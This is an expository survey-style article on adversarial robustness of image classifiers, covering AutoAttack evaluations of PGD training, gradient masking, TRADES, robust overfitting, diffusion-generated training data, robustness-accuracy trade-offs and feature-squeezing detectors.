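AutoAttack is a static attack, meaning it runs the same way against every defence, and Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test rather than a final one. RobustBench lists a model called MeanSparse with 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack but 68.94% under a version of APGD adapted to the operation that hides the model's gradients. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked set of attacks with an automatic search for combinations.

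### PGD training compared with other defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, not counting defences that use randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The PGD-trained challenge networks lost only 3.00 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on MNIST.

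AutoAttack changed the ranking of the defences. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu (2020) had reported robust accuracy of 68.7% and Wang and Zhang (2019) 66.9%, about 20 points above the PGD-trained network. Under AutoAttack, their models fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the PGD-trained network's 44.04%. A model by Pang and colleagues (2020) fell from 31.4% to zero. Going by the published numbers, several defences appeared to have overtaken PGD training when they were weaker.

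The results of the separate attacks also show how reliable the PGD-trained networks' gradients are. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy APGD alone reduced accuracy to 44.75%, within a point of the result for all four attacks combined. This fits the conjecture that PGD finds nearly everything a gradient attack can find. On MNIST, both versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 90.57%, but Square Attack reduced it to 88.56% without using gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a symptom of gradient masking, though the gap here is only two points.

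PGD training was also not the best available defence on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that their model correctly classifies at least 93.32% of test images under every change within ε = 0.3. The PGD-trained network's accuracy after all the attacks was lower, at 88.00%.

### Larger budgets and other norms

The second weakness appears once the attacker's budget differs from the one used in training. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the PGD-trained MNIST network with many methods and measured the smallest change that fooled it on each image. At ε = 0.3 the network classified 88% of images correctly, but changes of at most 0.34 fooled it on half of them, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary network.

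Much of this gain comes from the data. An ordinary network that first rounded every pixel to black or white also had a median of 0.34, although it kept only 64% accuracy at 0.3. Schott and colleagues' defence builds a generative model of each digit. The version with rounded pixels scored 77% at 0.3, compared with 88% for PGD training, but its median was higher, at 0.44, and it would have clearly beaten PGD training at 0.35. The choice of ε can therefore decide which of two defences looks better.

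Attacks under other norms did more damage. In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" against PGD even at an L2 budget of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. Schott and colleagues added attacks that use only the network's final decision. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the network misclassifies the image, then restores pixels one by one while the error persists.

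| Attack and budget on MNIST | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient attack, L2 = 1.5 | 13% | 88% |
| Boundary Attack, L2 = 1.5 | 21% | 37% |
| Strongest L2 attack on each image, L2 = 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| Pointwise Attack, up to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

The Boundary Attack fooled the PGD-trained network with a median L2 change of only 1.4, although the network looks almost immune in L2 under the gradient attack and the original paper's figure implied more than 5. The training still gave some L2 robustness, since the ordinary network's median was 1.1. But it reduced L0 robustness. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool the PGD-trained network, compared with nine for the ordinary one.

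### How the learned thresholds mask gradients

Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) traced the false L2 result to the thresholding filters in the network's first layer. With an L2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can raise 14 black pixels to 0.4 each (√(14 × 0.4²) ≈ 1.497), which puts all 14 above the threshold of about 0.3.

A gradient attack cannot find this change. The filter is flat at a black pixel, so its gradient there is zero and does not reveal that a larger change would raise the output. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss and found that it resembled a step. An attack without gradients tries the larger change and checks the result.

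The same filters don't cause PGD to miss adversarial examples in this way under the L∞ budget used for training, because a black pixel can't reach the step within that budget. This explains how the network could be robust to L∞ changes and only appear robust to L2 ones. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also found that thresholding filters correlate strongly with vulnerability to gradient-free attacks in L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels).

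### Training against several kinds of change

An obvious remedy is to train against every kind of change that matters. Tramèr and Boneh tried this in two ways. For each training image, they ran one attack per kind of change, then trained either on all the attacked versions or only on the one with the highest loss.

Training on L∞, L2 and L1 changes together worked badly on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, and let the attacker choose the most harmful of the three changes for each image. The network trained only on L∞ changes kept 6.8% accuracy, and training on all three raised this to about 50%. The new networks had again learned thresholds, which stopped the L∞ attack and masked the gradients that the other two attacks needed. Training on L1 or L2 changes alone seemed to produce real robustness, yet the L∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient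 attacks in those norms than the networks trained for them. Training to minimise the loss under a gradient attack can therefore favour gradient masking over robustness, even when the attack is strong. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks instead, which would take a lot of computation.

For other combinations, joint training came closer to the accuracy of separate networks. Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels are easy to search exhaustively, so gradient masking can't hide a weakness to them. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 4/255, half the usual L∞ budget. In the table below, the attacker chooses the more harmful of two kinds of change for each image. The last column gives the lower of the accuracies of two separate networks, each tested only on the kind of change it was trained on.

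| Dataset and changes | Trained on L∞ only | Trained on the worst of both | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ or rotation and shift | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ or L1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ or rotation and shift | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

PGD training in L∞ alone gives almost no protection against rotations and shifts. Joint training restores most of that protection but lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points. It also takes more computation, since each extra kind of change needs its own attack on every image. On CIFAR-10 the jointly trained networks fitted their training data perfectly, so they lost accuracy because they generalized less well to new images.

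Part of this loss in robustness may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial task with one strong feature, usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the correct class. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse the average of every weak feature but hardly affects the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak ones, which averages 200, by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the first attacker and fails against the second, while one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. No classifier for this task can have an average error below one half across the two attacks, so none can do better than always choosing the same class. The trade-off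 is less extreme for real images, as the modest loss on CIFAR-10 indicates.

Even jointly trained networks are vulnerable to attacks that mix several kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh split the attack budget between them, for instance into a rotation of up to 15 degrees, a shift of up to 1.5 pixels and half the L∞ budget. Such mixtures lowered the accuracy of the jointly trained MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6% and that of the CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark, now ranks CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, including elastic distortions and colour changes.

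### Recent attacks and what survived them

New attacks continue to redefine the permitted changes. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes each change to an image as a sum of small striped patterns, each with its own position, frequency and orientation. Because the patterns overlap, the method gives less weight to those that largely duplicate others. Under the resulting measure of size, the permitted changes form an ellipsoid around the image instead of a box. Like PGD, the attack takes gradient steps and projects back into the permitted set after each one. Kouni and colleagues report that it outperformed the pixel-based and frequency-based attacks they compared it with, including on adversarially trained models from RobustBench, and that its adversarial examples transferred well to other architectures. But an ellipsoid and an L∞ box permit different changes,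 so these results don't show that the models' robust accuracy at 8/255 is wrong.

Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by a few points within the perturbation budget used in training, but didn't break them as the Carlini-Wagner attack had broken defensive distillation. In 2020 Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences they tested were mostly variations or fine-tuned versions of PGD training.

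## How the training recipe has changed, and what robustness costs in accuracy

Researchers call almost every descendant of PGD training "adversarial training", although their accuracies under attack now differ by tens of percentage points. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the PGD-trained challenge network has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best later recipe reaches about 74%. The later recipe uses a different loss, averages the network's parameters over the course of training, and trains a larger network on far more images.

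### TRADES

The loss in PGD training leaves out the unaltered image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's error under attack into the ordinary error on unaltered images and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary. Their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 15.08% of unaltered test images and another 28.31% under attack, for a total of 43.39%.

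Their method, TRADES, has one term in the loss for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(p(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for image x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they are equal. The label y appears only in the first term, so the second term penalises any shift in the prediction under attack, even if the original prediction was wrong. β sets the balance between the two terms.

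Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 after the attack. PGD training computes its loss from the 0.6 alone, which gives 0.51. The TRADES loss is 0.11 for the unaltered image plus β times 0.23 for the shift between the two predictions. The total is 0.33 at β = 1 and 1.46 at β = 6, and at β = 6 nearly all of the loss comes from the shift.

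The training attack also changes, because it now maximises the divergence. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so its gradient there is also zero. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image first, so that the attack has a gradient to follow.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β with a small residual network on CIFAR-10, which they tested with 20 steps of PGD:

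| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy barely changed over the same range.

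With a wide network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The gain of almost ten points seemed to come from a better loss.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Most of that gain had another cause. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tracked the model's accuracy on attacked test images. It peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this effect robust overfitting. Test accuracy rarely declines this way in ordinary training, so researchers usually train for as long as they can.

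The decline appeared on every dataset tested, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes). The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with L∞ budgets.

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

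The remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network regularly during training and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. The published TRADES result already depended on an early version of the network. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack, slightly above the figure published for TRADES.

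Choosing the version with the highest test accuracy biases the result upward, because the same images are used to select the model and to evaluate it. Rice and colleagues therefore held back 1,000 training images and used those to choose instead. On a smaller network, the version chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the version with the best test result, so the bias was slight.

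They also tried penalising large parameters, masking out patches of each image, and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better on its own than early stopping. More data did help, and they reached 59.8% with early stopping after adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier to the training set. Wider networks overfitted in the same way, but their best versions still improved with width.

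### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Other researchers tried to make training faster. A one-step attack reduces each update from eight forward-backward passes to two, but the FGSM-trained networks of 2017 had failed completely under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made one-step training work by starting each attack at a random point in the box and taking one step slightly longer than ε. Six minutes of training gave about 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, close to the 2017 result.

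But one-step training can fail abruptly. Within about one pass through the training images, accuracy under PGD may drop to nearly zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Rice and colleagues distinguish this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, from robust overfitting, a slower decline that also affects training with many steps.

The collapse occurs because the attack relies on the loss being almost linear inside the box. Training can lower the loss by bending its surface so that the attack's single long step lands on a harmless point, even though PGD would still find a harmful one nearby. The attack then produces no useful adversarial examples, so training no longer corrects the network. Wong and colleagues checked for the collapse by running PGD on a few training images, and stopped training when accuracy on the attacked images fell. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020),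 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, instead added a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction across the box.

### Training for larger margins

In principle, a network could become robust without training on attacked images if training directly moved the decision boundary away from the data. The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two ways of enlarging it. The simple method, from Elsayed and colleagues (2018), estimates the margin from one gradient calculation, dividing the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the size of that gap's gradient. The complex method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), searches for the boundary with FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and calculates more accurately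 how the margin varies with the network's parameters.

Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simple method to see which matter. They used VGG-16, a comparatively small network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and left out the generated images and parameter averaging that the original DyART used. For each variant, the table gives the version with the best accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy.

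| Training | Clean accuracy | Under APGD, cross-entropy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With an initial period of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With that period and a steep penalty on small margins | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple method with FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

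Brooks and colleagues concluded that the initial period and the steep penalty contribute greatly to robustness. The AutoAttack results contradict this, since the variant with both kept only 0.13% accuracy. This is probably because the simple method treats the size of the gradient as a constant during training, so training can increase the estimated margin by enlarging all the scores without moving the boundary. Larger scores also shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, a weakness that Croce and Hein found in an earlier defence.

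Only DyART kept real robustness, which Brooks and colleagues attribute to its more accurate margin gradients, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. They didn't train a VGG-16 with PGD training or TRADES, so we can't tell from this experiment whether DyART is better than either.

### Generated images and weight averaging

The 2017 networks generalized poorly. Training on more images was an obvious remedy, and diffusion models made such images easy to produce. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

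In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better image generator also gives a more robust classifier. They replaced DDPM, the diffusion model used by earlier record-holders, with a newer one, EDM. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but EDM's are statistically closer to real photographs. EDM's FID, a measure of that distance, is 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM.

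For their smallest set, they generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Each training epoch still used 50,000 images, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so it took no longer than before. They trained with TRADES at β = 5.

The results below all come from the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, 16 times the standard width and 267 million parameters.

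| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million from DDPM (2021) | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million from EDM (2023) | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million from EDM (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

One million images from the better generator did almost as much for robustness as 100 million from the older one, and more for clean accuracy. Some of the 13.6-point gain between the first and last rows must come from other changes, since the 2020 network trained for 200 epochs and the last one for 2,000. But the EDM images also helped make the longer training worthwhile, since Wang and colleagues found that they eliminated robust overfitting. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, as five runs of one smaller network had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. For comparison, Wang and colleagues list an early-stopped PGD network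 from Rice and colleagues at 53.42%.

The recipe also uses weight averaging. Training keeps a second copy of the parameters, which after each update becomes 99.5% of its old value plus 0.5% of the new parameters. Any one update's contribution fades to about 37% after 200 more updates, so the copy smooths out short-lived swings. Researchers use the averaged copy as the finished network. Wang and colleagues used weight averaging throughout their main comparison, so the table does not show its gain separately.

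Besides supplying images, a diffusion model can help train a robust classifier through its internal representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that aligning the classifier's internal representations with the diffusion model's consistently improved adversarial training across settings and datasets.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much robustness more computation can buy. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, with seven generator settings of differing quality. They then fitted the test loss to a formula that researchers had used for language models:

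L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality, because poor images limit the network no matter how many there are.

Bartoldson and colleagues also calculated how best to divide computation between network size and the number of training images. With images from a good generator, a hundredfold increase in computation should go into a network about 13 times as large and about 7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the factors are about 29 and 3.5, because additional poor images help little. Earlier record-holders were far from the best division. With the same training computation as the previous record-holder, a network a third of the size scored one point higher under AutoAttack. Their best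 network trained on 300 million generated images, used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and reached 74%.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as that network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top GPUs of 2024. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is fragile, but a small test with people gave a similar ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues showed them images that AutoAttack had produced against the best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Not everyone recognised one altered horse as a horse. If the estimate is right, 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is not a sensible target.

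### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used an artificial task to argue that some loss of clean accuracy is inherent. In this task, as in a later one by Tramèr and Boneh, an L∞ attacker can reverse many weak features but not the one strong feature. For example, the strong feature might point to the correct class in 95% of inputs, while the weak ones together are almost always right.

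A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, or its total error would exceed 1%. On at least four fifths of them, it follows the weak features against the strong one. An attacker can reverse the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, which makes it indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier therefore gets at least four fifths of these altered inputs wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so it gives up 4 points of clean accuracy and gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy.

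Zhang and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. They divided a line into bands of width ε that alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points but is always wrong under attack, because the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring band. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Opponents of this view point out that both examples put the classes within the attacker's reach. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that differently labelled images in common datasets lie much further apart than twice the usual attack budget. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist, and the fault lies with current training methods. One remedy is to preserve clean accuracy by training on extra images. *Understanding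 and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes combining TRADES with robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels the extra images, and the robust network is trained to match those labels and keep its predictions stable under attack.

The results of Wang and colleagues at least partly support those who deny that robustness must reduce accuracy. On one architecture, better data and longer training raised clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6, so an unavoidable trade-off can't explain most of the early loss. But even when the images in a dataset are far apart, a permitted change to an image can still alter its correct label, and the human test suggests that this happens to about a tenth of attacked images. Training a network to keep the original label on such images may distort its answers on unaltered ones nearby.

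*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for that distortion. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the attack's changes pointed mostly away from this surface, at an average angle of 74 degrees. Yi and colleagues argue that training on images far from the surface bends the decision boundary needlessly. Their method, TART, attacks every image in a batch, then trains on the attacked versions of the half whose changes run furthest along the surface and on the unaltered versions of the rest. They report higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, though training takes 1.24 times as long. Some of this gain may come simply from putting unaltered images back into training.

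### Measuring the cost with VanillaBench

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, comparing each with several references, including the most accurate ordinary model on the Papers with Code leaderboards and an ordinary model of the same architecture.

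For the second comparison, Bunzel used published accuracies instead of training networks. He found an exact architectural match for 90 robust models and used a related architecture for another 94. Two had no match. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
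|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ = 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ = 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ = 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with the effects of different architectures and data. The matched comparison is more informative, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, contrary to Bunzel's claim. Many robust models trained on extra or generated images that the ordinary ones didn't have, which makes the loss look smaller. Some of the ordinary models substituted for a missing match are also too weak. For WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel used a smaller network with 95.34% accuracy, which is below the 96.0% of his reference for the smaller WideResNet-28-10.

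A direct test gives a similar result for early recipes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same wide architecture with each method on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell 9.8 points, from 95.29% with ordinary training to 85.49% with PGD training.

Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their average rose from 87.14% for models published in 2018 to 91.42% for those from 2024, and on ImageNet it rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Under the L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.27 points. Two models exceeded their matched references, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in L2 and 0.39 on ImageNet.

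### The current records and the recipes behind the name

In July 2026 the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel lists is 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. It comes from adding an operation called MeanSparse to a trained network, in this case a WideResNet-94-16 with about 365 million parameters. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the accuracy of another MeanSparse model by three points, so 75.28% is probably too high. A safer record is the 73.71% that RobustBench lists for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture and was trained on 300 million generated images. That is almost 30 points above the 2017 challenge network's 44.04%.

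On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy, at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. The model is a transformer called Swin-L with about 197 million parameters. It also uses MeanSparse, so the result needs the same caution. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models as trained without additional data.

The term "adversarial training" also covers methods that train one network with the help of another. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods in which a large robust teacher trains a smaller network from those in which a small guide trains alongside a larger one. In AdaGAT itself, the guide learns from unaltered images and their labels, and the larger network learns to match the guide's outputs on those images when given attacked versions of them.

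The table lists the main single-network recipes that a paper might mean by "adversarial training", each with a CIFAR-10 result at about 8/255. Results measured with PGD would be lower under AutoAttack.

| Recipe | Robust accuracy | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| One-step training on FGSM images | 0.0% | PGD, 20 steps |
| One-step training from a random start | about 45% | PGD |
| PGD training as in 2017 | 44.04% | AutoAttack |
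| PGD training with early stopping | 53.42% | AutoAttack |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 56.61% | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES, weight averaging and 50 million generated images | 70.69% | AutoAttack |
| The same with 300 million images and a larger network | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

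## How feature squeezing filters an image and detects an attack

Xu and colleagues based feature squeezing on the idea that digital images hold more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take about 16 million values, yet people easily recognise most things in black and white. A squeezer is a fixed operation that removes some of this detail. A useful squeezer undoes an attacker's change but barely affects the classifier's prediction on an unaltered image. A large difference between the predictions before and after squeezing therefore suggests an attack.

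### Fewer colour levels

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. The first squeezer reduces this to i bits. For a value x between 0 and 1, it computes:

round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With 4 bits, the multiplier is 15, so there are 16 levels about 0.067 apart. Suppose an attacker raises two pixel values by 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Original value | Value after the attack | Original, squeezed | Attacked, squeezed | Remaining change |
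|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.551 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.600 | 0.067 |

The filter removes the change to the first value and doubles the change to the second. The result depends only on whether the attack pushes a value past the midpoint between two levels. Xu and colleagues argued in an early version of their paper that small changes no longer have any impact at a lower resolution, but this is true only of changes that don't cross a midpoint. The levels are 17/255 apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8/255 crosses a midpoint in 8 cases out of 17 and grows to 17/255, so the average change stays at 8/255. Rounding concentrates the change on about half the pixels, which helps only if this breaks up the pattern that fooled the network.

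*Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a similar problem in networks that round their own internal values to save computation. Rounding reduces an attacker's change while it is small, but the change grows as it passes through the layers. These networks lost more accuracy under attack than ordinary ones. The paper proposes also limiting how much each layer can amplify a change.

Rounding works much better on MNIST because most of its pixels are almost pure black or white. A 1-bit filter turns every value below 0.5 into 0 and every other value into 1. A change of 0.3 can't flip a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, so most of the attack disappears. The filter lowered accuracy on unaltered digits only slightly, from 99.43% to 99.33%.

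Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, proved that rounding protects a network if pixel values form tight, widely separated clusters. In their idealised model, a network that withstands changes of a given size withstands changes five times as large once the filter is added. Colour photographs have no such gaps between pixel values. Rounding them to a few widely spaced levels destroys information the classifier needs, while rounding to many closely spaced levels leaves many pixels near a midpoint, where a small change can alter the level they round to.

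Fixed levels can also be in the wrong places for a dataset. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images in which one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. The 1-bit filter turns both into 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. They therefore tried choosing levels to fit each dataset, by repeatedly taking the most common pixel value and discarding the values close to it. This didn't solve the problem on CIFAR-10, because its pixel values didn't form separate clusters.

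### Median smoothing and non-local means

The second squeezer, the median filter, moves a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose an attacker has turned the middle pixel of this patch from 0.51 to white:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The median of the nine values is 0.51, so the filter restores the pixel exactly. A filter that used their average, 0.56, would leave part of the change.

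This makes median smoothing well suited to L0 attacks, which usually change a few pixels as much as possible and leave isolated specks. Rounding can't repair these specks, because a black pixel that the attacker has turned white stays white. But if an attacker raises all nine values in the patch by 0.03, the median also rises by 0.03, while rounding may remove many of these small changes.

Xu and colleagues mostly used a window of 2 by 2 pixels and replaced the pixel in the lower right corner. When the four values are sorted, two are in the middle, and the filter takes the larger. It therefore removes a white speck if it is the only one in the window, but not if there are two. A larger window removes more specks but blurs more of the image.

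The third squeezer, non-local means, replaces each small patch with a weighted average of similar patches from a wider area, giving more weight to closer matches. A setting of 11-3-4 means a search area of 11 by 11 pixels, patches of 3 by 3 and a filter strength of 4. If the errors in the patches are random and average zero, averaging nine equally good matches reduces them to about a third. An attacker's changes aren't random, so they may not cancel out in this way. Edges stay sharp because the filter averages them with similar edges. Xu and colleagues did not use the method on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

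They first tested each squeezer as a filter in front of the classifier. The table shows accuracy on 100 images per attack, all classified correctly before the attack. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks were designed to make the network choose the next class on the list. The last column gives clean accuracy.

| Dataset and squeezer | FGSM | CW, L∞ | CW, L2 | CW, L0 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
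| MNIST, none | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.43% |
| MNIST, 1-bit | 92% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 99.33% |
| MNIST, median 3×3 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 67% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 21% | 69% | 84% | 7% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, median 2×2 | 38% | 84% | 87% | 88% | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means 11-3-4 | 27% | 80% | 84% | 11% | 91.18% |

On MNIST the results match the reasoning above, with rounding better against small, widespread changes and the median filter better against L0 attacks. On CIFAR-10 the median filter did better than rounding against all four attacks, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 points, compared with 1.7 for rounding. Non-local means did almost as well as the median filter except against the L0 attack, probably because a patch with an extreme pixel has few close matches.

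Xu and colleagues advised against using a single squeezer as a defence. An attacker who knows about the 1-bit filter can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that a person sees plain grey but the filter produces any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Filters can still do well when attackers don't know about them. According to slides by Xu and colleagues, a 2-by-2 median filter combined with several models came fourth in a 2017 defence competition, scoring 91.20 against the winner's 95.32. They added that none of the top four entries could withstand an adaptive attack.

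### From filters to a detector

The detector uses the squeezers for comparison and leaves the final prediction to the original image. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record its probability for each class (the softmax output).
2. Apply each squeezer separately to the original image and run the same classifier on each result.
3. For each squeezer, add up the absolute differences between the original and the new probabilities. This sum is the L1 distance between the two outputs.
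4. Take the largest of these distances as the image's score.
5. Reject the image if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, return the original prediction.

Suppose there are three classes and the original image gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. After rounding, they are 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, a distance of 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. After median smoothing, they are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, a distance of 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60. The score is the larger distance, 1.60, and the detector rejects the image because this is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14. The detector would also reject the grey image made of 0.49s and 0.51s, because the network's prediction changes sharply when the filter turns it into a black-and-white picture.

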